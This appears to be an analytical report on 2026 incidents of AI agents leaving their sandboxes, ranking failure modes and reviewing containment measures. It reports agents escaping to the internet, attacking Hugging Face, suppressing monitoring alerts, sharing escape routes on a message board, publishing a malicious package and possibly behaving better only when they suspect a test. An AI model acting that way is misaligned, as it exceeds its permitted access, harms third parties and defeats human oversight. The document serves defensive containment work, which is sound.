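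OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. None of this suggests that the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are badly wrong, but an investigator with the power to demand records would not have faced the same pressures.

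Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's review of Anthropic's incidents. The terms cover transcripts from outside the period in question and allow employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

California is trying to get more information through the courts. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and that the company had ignored obvious signs of agents leaving their sandbox in the preceding weeks. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state says OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It is seeking civil penalties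 and a court order to change the company's practices.

No court has yet tested these allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Those reports at least partly support the claim about earlier warnings, but they do not settle whether the company's decisions were unlawful. The figure of 80 could include anything from a brief violation of a test's rules to a serious breach.

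The suit also cites OpenAI's later report, in October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Boone does not describe any agent leaving its environment in that case, but it matters for the other incidents because OpenAI and AISI both discovered theirs through alerts.

The public list of cases is probably incomplete. According to KQED, California's law on advanced AI requires developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Even a reportable incident need not become public. On July 20, one day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*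 (2026), that model was in limited internal use and had failed in ways that the company's existing tests did not catch. OpenAI paused access to it. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had come forward, so other developers that have reported no cases may not have looked for them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Route out | Faults in the environment | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
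| Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed April 2026 | Escape, at the operator's request | Too little public detail to sort | The agent messaged the researcher |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Escape to the internet; open path between agents | Bugs in the package service; design flaws in the shared credential and shared service; drift in continuing after warnings | An alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems |
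| OpenAI's model that posted to GitHub, disclosed July 2026 | Escape, according to KQED | Too little public detail to sort | Not clear from KQED's report |
| Claude in Irregular's environments, from January 2026 | Open path | Misconfigured internet access; design flaws in the prompt and the choice of company name | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Open path | Drift in an accepted risk; misconfigured prompts; design flaw in the missing limits on internet use | An alert about data leaving through Tor |

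## Which failures are likely to recur with capable agents

Most of the record concerns human attackers and researchers, and nearly all the agent cases fall within a few months of 2026. Using it to predict what agents will do takes an argument with five premises:

1. Operating faults have been more common than built-in ones.
2. Agents run so often that they meet even rare faults.
3. Agents can use the known weaknesses they meet.
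4. Agents can also find weaknesses that nobody knew about.
5. Agents will try to get out, or will at least take a way out when it helps with a task.

Two people could accept all five premises and still disagree about which failure to fear most. One might worry about forgotten network connections because setup mistakes are so common, and the other about the hypervisor because agents are skilled at finding bugs. The objections to each premise help to decide between these views.

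### How common each kind of fault has been

The US National Security Agency's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) rates weaknesses by how common they are and how much skill an attacker needs to exploit them. It rated misconfiguration as widespread and easy to exploit. Poor access control, such as weak login checks, was also widespread but took moderate skill to exploit. Weaknesses in the technology that separates cloud customers from each other were rare and took a lot of skill. That last category covers flaws in hypervisors, container software and processors, so most known virtual machine and container escapes belong to it.

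In January 2020, NSA knew of no reported case of anyone breaking the isolation of a major cloud platform. Researchers have since done so on Microsoft's container service and on Google's cloud, but as demonstrations rather than attacks. NSA's ratings are expert judgements, published without counts to support them.

More recent figures make the premise look out of date. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in the 2026 report by Verizon, the US telecoms company, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon (2026) says that vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Most software vulnerabilities are built-in faults.

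Verizon's explanation still supports much of it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the main problem was slow patching. The organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix had grown from 32 days to 43. Breaches through flaws that should have been patched long before count as operational drift. The data end in October 2025, so they mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

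The answer also depends heavily on whose cases we count. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) contains two sets of figures for the second half of 2025. One covers break-ins to systems that customers run on Google's cloud, and the other covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled across several companies' clouds and online services. The table adds figures for the first half of 2025, mostly from an earlier edition, *Cloud Threat Horizons*.

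| How attackers got in | Google's cloud, first half of 2025 | Google's cloud, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cases, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 2.9% | 44.5% | 2% |
| Credentials | 47.1% (weak or missing) | 27.2% (weak or missing) | 21% (stolen) |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% | 7% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% | No separate figure |

Software flaws account for 44.5% of the Google Cloud sample and 2% of the Mandiant sample, though both come from the same report and cover the same six months. Most of Mandiant's cases were data thefts, and attackers often began by deceiving staff or using a trusted supplier's access. Google warns that its cloud figures cover only part of the activity it observed.

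The best objection to the premise is that published cases are a biased sample, and nobody knows in which direction. They may overstate the share of failures caused by operating faults, because exposed databases are easy to find and attackers keep their escapes secret. But they may instead understate it, because software flaws get public identification numbers and press coverage, and there is no comparable register of firewalls left open by mistake.

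Counting faults instead of incidents avoids part of this problem, because the count does not depend on anyone noticing or reporting a breach. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 76% of customer accounts on Amazon's cloud had at least one exposed service, compared with 64% on Microsoft's and 8% on Google's. At least 68% of accounts on each of the three clouds had a misconfigured service. However, an account with one minor mistake counts the same as an account with fifty, and these figures cover cloud accounts rather than agent sandboxes.

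Breach statistics are also an imperfect guide to agent failures because they mostly describe how outsiders get in. An agent starts inside its sandbox, so the relevant faults are those it can reach from there.

The premise holds best in a narrower form, that weaknesses the operator could have corrected have caused far more trouble than zero-days. Whether wrong settings or missing patches rank first depends on the sample, and the share of missing patches that counts as drift is uncertain. Google Cloud saw attackers install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of one flaw's disclosure. Few owners could have patched by then, and under the sorting test a breach that early still counts as the result of a bug rather than drift.

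### Rare faults and many runs

Suppose an agent encounters and exploits a certain fault in 1 run out of 10,000. The chance that a single run passes without incident is 0.9999. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Runs | Average number of incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
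| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The rate in this example is close to real ones. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations in its environments. Anthropic first found six runs with incidents among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs is still 98.6%. Such totals build up quickly, since Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to do it.

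By the same arithmetic, a short trial is poor evidence of safety. If a fault causes an incident in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, a trial of 1,000 runs would finish without an incident about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without an incident.

The runs are not independent, although all of this assumes they are. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, the one with the clashing company name. The fault was specific to that environment, so runs in other environments could not have encountered it.

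Concentrating runs in one test environment makes an incident less likely, but leads to more incidents if that environment is faulty. Suppose one of 100 environments has an open path that agents take in 1 run out of 100, so the average rate across all environments is 1 in 10,000. An operator who spreads 10,000 runs evenly will put 100 in the faulty environment and have a 63% chance of at least one incident. An operator who puts all 10,000 runs in one environment, picked at random, has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty one, but would then have about 100 incidents. The average number of incidents is one in both cases.

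Agents that share what they learn violate the assumption in a different way. Once one of OpenAI's agents posted a discovery on the message board that METR investigated, the others no longer had to discover it themselves. The formula may still give a fair estimate of when the first agent will find a way out, but not of how many will follow.

The incident rate also changes. Irregular's incidents usually came late in a simulation, so letting agents work longer will probably lead to more incidents per run. Drift can raise the rate even when nobody touches the environment. Repairs lower it, but only after somebody notices the fault, which took months in Anthropic's case.

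The premise is therefore strong for large AI companies and the firms that test their models. It is weaker for a business that runs an agent 300 times a year, since a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would give it about a 3% chance of an incident that year. But if thousands of such businesses use the same product with the same default settings, some will encounter the fault.

### What agents do with known weaknesses

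*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, an 18-task test released in March 2026. The paper reports that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common setup mistakes and sometimes escaped through known flaws that were harder to exploit. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once.

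Marchand and colleagues built a known flaw into each task, confirmed that it worked, and told the model to escape. Nobody was watching for intruders. The test therefore measures how often a model gets out when a way out exists, not how often a real sandbox has one. The researchers warn that their results do not show how likely an agent is to compromise a well-defended system.

Part of the improvement may also come from larger budgets. The researchers gave the original models up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and later gave Mythos Preview and the other new models 100 million. In the original tests, where many attempts cost about a dollar, success rose steadily with the budget. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so a reassuring result applies only to the budget tested.

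But models also used weaknesses that nobody had planted. While building the test, the researchers discovered four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login details left in the virtual machine around the container. Most operators probably leave more weaknesses like these, because they are not containment specialists as these researchers were.

In an earlier case outside the benchmark, OpenAI's o1 model found during a 2024 hacking exercise that the interface controlling the test's containers was exposed by mistake, and used it to read protected files. In the incidents Anthropic announced in July 2026, Claude relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and needed no complex vulnerability.

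The objection therefore limits what the benchmark can show but does little to weaken the premise. Agents can exploit common weaknesses, and they have exploited some that nobody meant to leave. How often they get the chance depends on how common the weaknesses are, so this premise depends on the base rates.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

The NSA considered hypervisor flaws rare partly because finding and exploiting them was difficult and expensive. If AI models make that work cheap, a ranking based on human attackers will understate the danger. The experiments by Trail of Bits and others show that the cost has started to fall.

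In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a model tries to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine program used by cloud services that let a guest write to its host's memory. The program was written in a language designed to prevent such errors, but code that controls hardware has to bypass some of the language's protections, and the flaw was in one of those places. The model could not turn it into a working escape.

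Agents also come with new software, which adds more bugs. The organisers of the Pwn2Own contest introduced a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three listed products, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only got a model to say something forbidden, so these faults were in the software around the models.

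Defenders can use the same models, with some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before releasing it, and each fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of malformed inputs. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers to some extent, but developers now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

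So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which had reached 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 fixes, about 12% of those reported. The models had also found flaws in isolation software, including a serious one in Firecracker and a less serious one in runc.

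Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. An outside check by the security company VulnCheck found that five months into the programme, 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had a fix. People still have to confirm and report each flaw, then write and distribute the patch. Anthropic acknowledged in May that this work was the bottleneck.

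These low percentages do not prove that defenders are losing, because patches take time and some maintainers might fix flaws without telling Anthropic. The companies that depend on Firecracker or KVM have more money and staff than most open-source projects, so they may fix flaws in them sooner. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw while its maintainer prepares a fix, but another developer's model could still find the same flaw.

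Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. Each published fix therefore turns an unknown flaw into a known one, which stays dangerous until operators install the patch. If operators keep taking 43 days to do so, a successful campaign to find bugs will temporarily increase the number of known, unpatched flaws. Agents will probably make new bugs a larger part of the record than they have been, but the growth in unpatched old bugs may be larger.

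### Whether agents will try

An agent can leave through an open path without wanting to escape. It may follow a link or try the next address on a list. The premise that an agent wants to escape therefore matters less for open paths than for escapes, which take deliberate work.

The best evidence that agents will do that work comes from tasks they could not finish as intended. Several of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI began when an agent could not reach its target or had an impossible assignment. The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package shows how far an agent may go. According to Anthropic, the model needed an account on the package registry, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that did not require one.

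Models differ widely in persistence. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in theirs. GPT-5.2 also often paused to question whether it was authorised. Developers can train a model to be more or less persistent, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and customers generally want agents that finish their work.

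Agents can also go out of bounds during ordinary tasks. Rashidi describes a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. This behaviour is much milder than attacking a stranger's server, but it is far more common than the attacks in Anthropic's review, and a boundary has to handle both.

There are two reasons to expect agents to try to escape containment less often in future. First, the incidents occurred in tests that developers and AISI ran with some protections switched off, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did. Second, newer models may behave better, although Anthropic's first evidence for this did not hold up in its reruns.

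AISI later produced better evidence by replaying the scenario in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test.

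That last detail makes the improvement hard to interpret. If the newer models attack less because they have better judgement, they should also attack less in real work. If they attack less because they suspect somebody is watching, they may behave differently when they think nobody is. The replays cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Improved models will reduce the number of attacks only if the attack rate falls faster than use grows. If a new model is ten times less likely to attack but operators run it ten times as often, the expected number of attacks stays the same. The premise is the least certain of the five because developers' training choices could raise or lower the attack rate, but current rates are high enough that no operator of many agents should count on all of them staying inside voluntarily.

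### The claim that no boundary can hold

Some people believe that no boundary can hold a sufficiently capable system. If they are right, a ranking of failures is useful only until agents become that capable. They argue that a useful agent must produce output, which a machine processes or a person reads, and that each output is a chance to influence something outside the boundary. A more capable agent can think of more ways to do this than its operators can anticipate, so at some level of ability it will find one that works on the hardware, the software or the people.

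Researchers took these possibilities seriously long before agents could act on them. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's 2017 guidelines, as Marchand and colleagues summarise them, identify seven problems of AI containment, including information leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the container. SandboxEscapeBench tests only part of this range and leaves out hypervisor escapes, processor leaks and persuasion, so a perfect defence against its 18 tasks would not refute the claim.

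There is also a mathematical argument that an operator can never be sure a contained system is safe. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some forbidden thing. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve that problem for all programs.

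The mathematical result is sound, but it applies less to containment than it seems to. It concerns predicting what any program will do, and a boundary can limit a program's actions without predicting them. An operator can refuse to run programs it cannot check, or remove an ability altogether. For example, a computer with no network hardware cannot send network traffic, whatever program it runs. Some limits also hold however intelligent the agent is. A very slow channel would take centuries to carry a large model's weights.

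A more basic complaint is that the words "sufficiently capable" make the claim impossible to disprove, because whenever a boundary holds, the claim's supporters can answer that the system was not capable enough. The claim also leaves out the risk of getting caught. In the longer SandboxEscapeBench runs, agents often crashed their own sandboxes while trying to escape, as happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. In a real deployment, a crash attracts attention and stops the agent from doing anything more. But that protection depends on what people do next. OpenAI's agents knocked a service offline in July and were back on the internet within a day of its restart.

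The claim is strongest where a person reads what the agent writes, because a short message can be enough to persuade someone, and limiting bandwidth will not prevent that. The maintainer refused when Mythos 5 pressed them to approve malicious code, but we can infer little from one refusal about how people would respond to a much more persuasive system. For now, the claim is a reason to trust any ranking less as agents improve. The incidents of 2026 can be explained without it, since agents mostly used faults that a competent person could have found.

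### The failures in order of likelihood

The ranking below orders failures by how likely they are to recur over the next few years, assuming operators keep working roughly as they do now. It doesn't account for how much harm each failure would do, and a new hypervisor bug that exposes every guest on a machine could do more damage than a dozen open paths.

| Rank | Failure | Main reason for its place | Confidence |
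|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open paths | Common, easy to miss, and usable without skill or intent | High |
| 2 | Permitted services turned into routes | Most working agents need at least one such service | High |
| 3 | Unpatched known flaws | Attackers and agents move faster than patching | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Sharing between agents | Likely wherever many agents use one service | Moderate |
| 5 | New bugs | Growing quickly from a low base | Low to moderate |
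| 6 | Physical emissions | Somebody outside must be ready to receive them | High |

Open paths come first because the prediction that they will recur depends least on the disputed premises. They would recur even if agents never found a new bug and rarely tried to escape. They can also go unnoticed for months, as the one in Irregular's environments did.

Permitted services are a close second, and the top two could easily be reversed. An operator can find and close a forgotten connection, but an agent that installs software has to reach a package service somehow. The Cowork upload and OpenAI's Artifactory installation both became routes out in this way. Open paths rank slightly higher because an operator knows that a permitted service exists and can monitor it, and because an agent may first have to defeat the service's restrictions. Failures of permitted services often result from a design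 flaw in the operator's plan, so the premise about operating faults cannot determine the ranking by itself.

Unpatched flaws rank third because an agent has to recognise the flaw and make an attack work, though this is now a fairly small obstacle for leading models. The bigger uncertainty is how quickly vendors will update their agent sandboxes, since one update can protect thousands of customers.

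Sharing between agents is harder to rank. It usually multiplies other failures rather than giving agents a way out by itself. The public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's message boards and the accounts that AISI's agents left for later agents. An operator who runs one agent at a time can ignore sharing, but it may rank near the top for one who runs thousands on shared services.

The ranking of new bugs is the least certain. A year ago it would have been mostly speculation, but OpenAI's agents have since used several new bugs to reach the internet. They still rank below easier ways out, because an agent that can use one of those has no need to look for a bug. Leaks through shared processors rank below new bugs but above physical emissions, which need a receiver outside the machine.

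Better default settings could move open paths down the list of likely failures. On Google's cloud, 8% of accounts had an exposed service, compared with 76% on Amazon's. This suggests that a provider's choices matter a great deal, although the two companies' customers may also differ. But closing the easy routes can send attackers to harder ones. Google Cloud suggests that this happened on its own cloud in 2025, when software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5% of break-ins as credential problems and misconfigurations declined. If agents respond the same way, unpatched flaws and new bugs will move up the list first in the environments that operators have sealed most carefully.

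The backlog of AI-discovered flaws could change this ranking sooner. If maintainers publish thousands of fixes in a few months and operators install them no faster than before, unpatched known flaws could become the most common failure. If the fixes reach most systems quickly, failures from both kinds of software flaw would become less likely, and failures through the services that agents are allowed to use would probably become the most common.

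Better records might also show that the order is already wrong. Anthropic and AISI have said how many runs they examined as well as how many went wrong, but few other operators have. If more did, including those that found nothing, researchers could compare rates across companies and kinds of environment, which they can't do with only a list of incidents.

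## What each kind of failure requires of containment

An operator has to prepare for each class of fault separately, because patching a hypervisor does not close a firewall rule that somebody left open. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed how they contain agents after the incidents of summer 2026, and governments began to publish advice. So far there is much better evidence about what these organisations adopted than about how well it works.

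### Bugs and design flaws

An operator can't patch a bug that nobody has found, but can arrange a system so that a single bug matters less. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to plan for agents that will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

The simplest step is to remove whatever the agent doesn't need. The Trail of Bits test, which used one model, gives this some support, although researchers later got past a small hypervisor through the host's kernel.

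A second boundary helps most when it differs in kind from the first. An attacker can use one kernel bug to escape two nested containers, but the same bug may not let them escape a virtual machine around both. Separate virtual machines protected Microsoft's other customers in this way in late 2021. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, and it limits their network access both at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster of computers.

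Fast patching deals with bugs that somebody has already found. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists patching among the immediate priorities, and NSA reports validating its recommendations against attack plans generated by AI models. That evidence is useful, but the guide is written for defending networks against intruders, not for containing agents. With agents, the harder problem may be knowing what to patch. The old version of Firecracker in e2b showed that an operator needs to track the isolation software inside a product as well as the product itself.

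Shared services need more than a patch. OpenAI's first repair in July left the shared package service in place, and agents soon rebuilt their message board on it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the operator creates a package service for one run and destroys it afterwards, agents in other runs cannot read notes left there. OpenAI has chosen to isolate, restrict or replace the services that its high-risk agents can reach.

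A design flaw in the operator's own plan requires a new plan. For example, Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected to the internet, whereas the false claim would give a model that believed it a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

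### Two layers with a shared weakness

Suppose a sandbox has two layers and each fails in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1/100 × 1/100 of runs, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that in 1 run out of 500 (0.2%) a common cause opens both layers at once, while each layer's total failure rate stays at 1 in 100. In the remaining 99.8% of runs, each layer fails independently with probability *q* = (0.01 − 0.002) / 0.998, or about 0.008. The chance that both fail in a given run is 0.002 + 0.998 × *q*², which is about 0.00206, or 1 in 485. Over 100,000 runs, that is about 206 expected double failures, compared with 10 if the layers always failed independently.

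| Arrangement | Runs in which every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, common cause in 1 run in 500 | 1 in 485 |
| Three layers, same common cause opens all three | 1 in 500 |
| Two layers, common cause in 1 run in 1,000 | 1 in 925 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness as the first two prevents almost no failures, while halving the chance that the shared weakness defeats them all nearly halves the failures. An operator with two decent layers should therefore spend the next month looking for weaknesses the layers share.

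OpenAI's package service was one such common cause, because both layers let agents use it. The agent that took over its virtual machine on 9 July then used the service to get around the network controls. NVIDIA's toolkit was another, since one flaw in it could undermine both ordinary containers and gVisor. A false belief can also be a common cause. If everybody thinks a test is offline, nobody checks the firewall or watches for outgoing traffic.

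The calculation treats failures as accidents, but an agent can try to breach a barrier deliberately. It can also get past independent controls one at a time. The agent on 9 July got past the virtual machine first and dealt with the network later, so OpenAI overstates the protection when it argues that agents must get past all the controls simultaneously. Extra layers mostly delay a persistent agent, and the delay helps little unless somebody notices the first breach.

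### Sealing the environment and checking the seal

When someone forgets a step in setting up a sandbox, the mistake is easier to notice if the sandbox starts with no outbound access, because the agent's task breaks and somebody investigates. If the sandbox starts open, the mistake can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and to keep the key for that connection outside the sandbox. The US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with a monitored gateway for any traffic. AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its cyber tests, so staff have to justify each decision to allow it.

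Because settings can still be wrong, Anthropic also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A basic check runs inside the sandbox, tries to reach several outside addresses, and cancels the evaluation if any respond. Such a check would very probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environments before the first run.

OpenAI's containers would have passed it, because the way out was a permitted service. Somebody has to search for routes like that, and Anthropic wants testers to give the job to the model they are about to test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because a successful trial is itself an escape, people supervise it closely, and it runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

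In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Checking a list of blocked addresses would not have shown how much an agent could learn from inside the sandbox. In July, AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the platform.

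Some direct evidence suggests that these searches are worth the effort. Anthropic scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In the evaluations run in its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources.

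Anthropic and AISI have also started checking that each task has a legitimate solution. This removes one reason for an agent to look for an escape route, but it does not close any.

### Preventing drift

A temporary exception usually stays open until somebody remembers to close it. An expiry date closes it automatically unless somebody renews it, and anyone who still needs it will notice when it stops working. The case for expiry dates rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but they take little effort to add. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) similarly recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

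OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so establishing a guarantee once is not enough. Expiry dates do not help either when each change looks harmless by itself. An operator can write down a few guarantees, such as that no agent can reach the public internet and that no two agents can exchange messages, and keep trying to break them. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this.

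A supervised attack of a day or two on the rebuilt package service before the July restart could plausibly have found the route that agents took soon afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA now include verifying containment before agents resume work among their ten practices. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that they also want company executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart.

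An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe problems. If the responders cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied to the scanning alert of 27 June. On a strict reading, the new rule would have required a pause then, because the scanning was real, but a responder could still have dismissed the alert as normal for a hacking test. The rule will work better if OpenAI counts an alert as a false positive only when the agent stayed within its permitted targets, rather than whenever its behaviour looked normal for a test.

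False alarms are the main difficulty with such rules. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 contains a real incident, and a monitor catches every incident but also flags 1% of harmless runs. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm takes 30 minutes to dismiss, staff will spend 50 hours on them, about as long as Irregular usually has for a whole set of evaluations. People who have dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too, as Vaughan's account of NASA suggests.

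One way around this is to make the first response automatic and minimally disruptive. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends that task and alerts a person, so a false alarm ends one run rather than the entire evaluation. Staff can then reserve the larger pause for alerts that affect several runs or a shared service. Both responses require a working shutdown mechanism, which the Australian guidance advises operators to test in advance.

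Developers should review old risk judgements whenever a stronger model arrives, as well as on scheduled dates. AISI based its decision to allow open internet access on earlier models, so it should have reviewed that decision when a stronger one arrived. Developers should apply the same rule to models they never intend to release, since an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Giving agents a larger budget should also trigger a review, because OpenAI found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work.

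Operators also cannot assume that a newer model will be easier to contain. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Measures adopted and measures tested

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluations. The table separates what each organisation had put in place from what it was still working on when it described its changes.

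| Organisation | In place | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Virtual machines for high-risk code; no internet for high-risk work except a cached service; monitoring of reasoning in frontier training and evaluation | Company-wide tools to halt evaluations; automatic stops when nobody answers an alert |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Real-time classifier; stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; rules for outside testers | Repairs to the misconfigurations it found; review of some paused training environments |
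| AISI, 1 October | Tighter internet controls; real-time monitoring; redesigned evaluations | Later phases of its security work |

OpenAI and Anthropic described their changes within weeks of the incidents, too early to measure results. OpenAI's best evidence comes from applying new controls to old records. Besides the reasoning monitor, it tried a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that this would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for, and a monitor that detects last summer's attack may miss a different kind.

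Monitoring can also lose its value if models learn to avoid it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this work. With so much data, that advice is hard to follow unless people concentrate on the small share of records that an automated monitor flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

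A few months without an incident would not show that the new controls work either, because ruling out such rare incidents takes tens of thousands of clean runs. Deliberate attempts to break the controls would show sooner whether they work, especially if outsiders made them. The US agencies recommend independent auditors, but critics quoted by CyberScoop say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research and should use established security firms. However, OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, one of the largest such firms, to validate key findings about the Hugging Face incident.

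None of the new guidance is binding. CyberScoop calls the October practices the US government's most detailed advice so far on securing test environments, but they are voluntary. The Australian guidance covers only test environments, not the systems in which agents do ordinary work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate any. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments go beyond advice and require developers, and the companies that host or deploy models, to secure the systems they control. Irregular promised a white paper on safe evaluation practices but does not appear to have published it yet.

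### The case for leaving a connection open

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. If a sealed test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, which could harm far more people than a mishap during testing. AISI allowed internet access for a similar reason.

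This is a serious argument for some access in some tests, but it doesn't justify an open connection. A tester can often supply in advance what an attacker would download, or serve web pages from a stored copy. If a test needs the live internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt any run that leaves its permitted scope, which is a reasonable condition. The people on the other end of the connection never agreed to take part in the test. An open connection can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's agents used theirs to look for a way around the exercise that was supposed to measure their skill.

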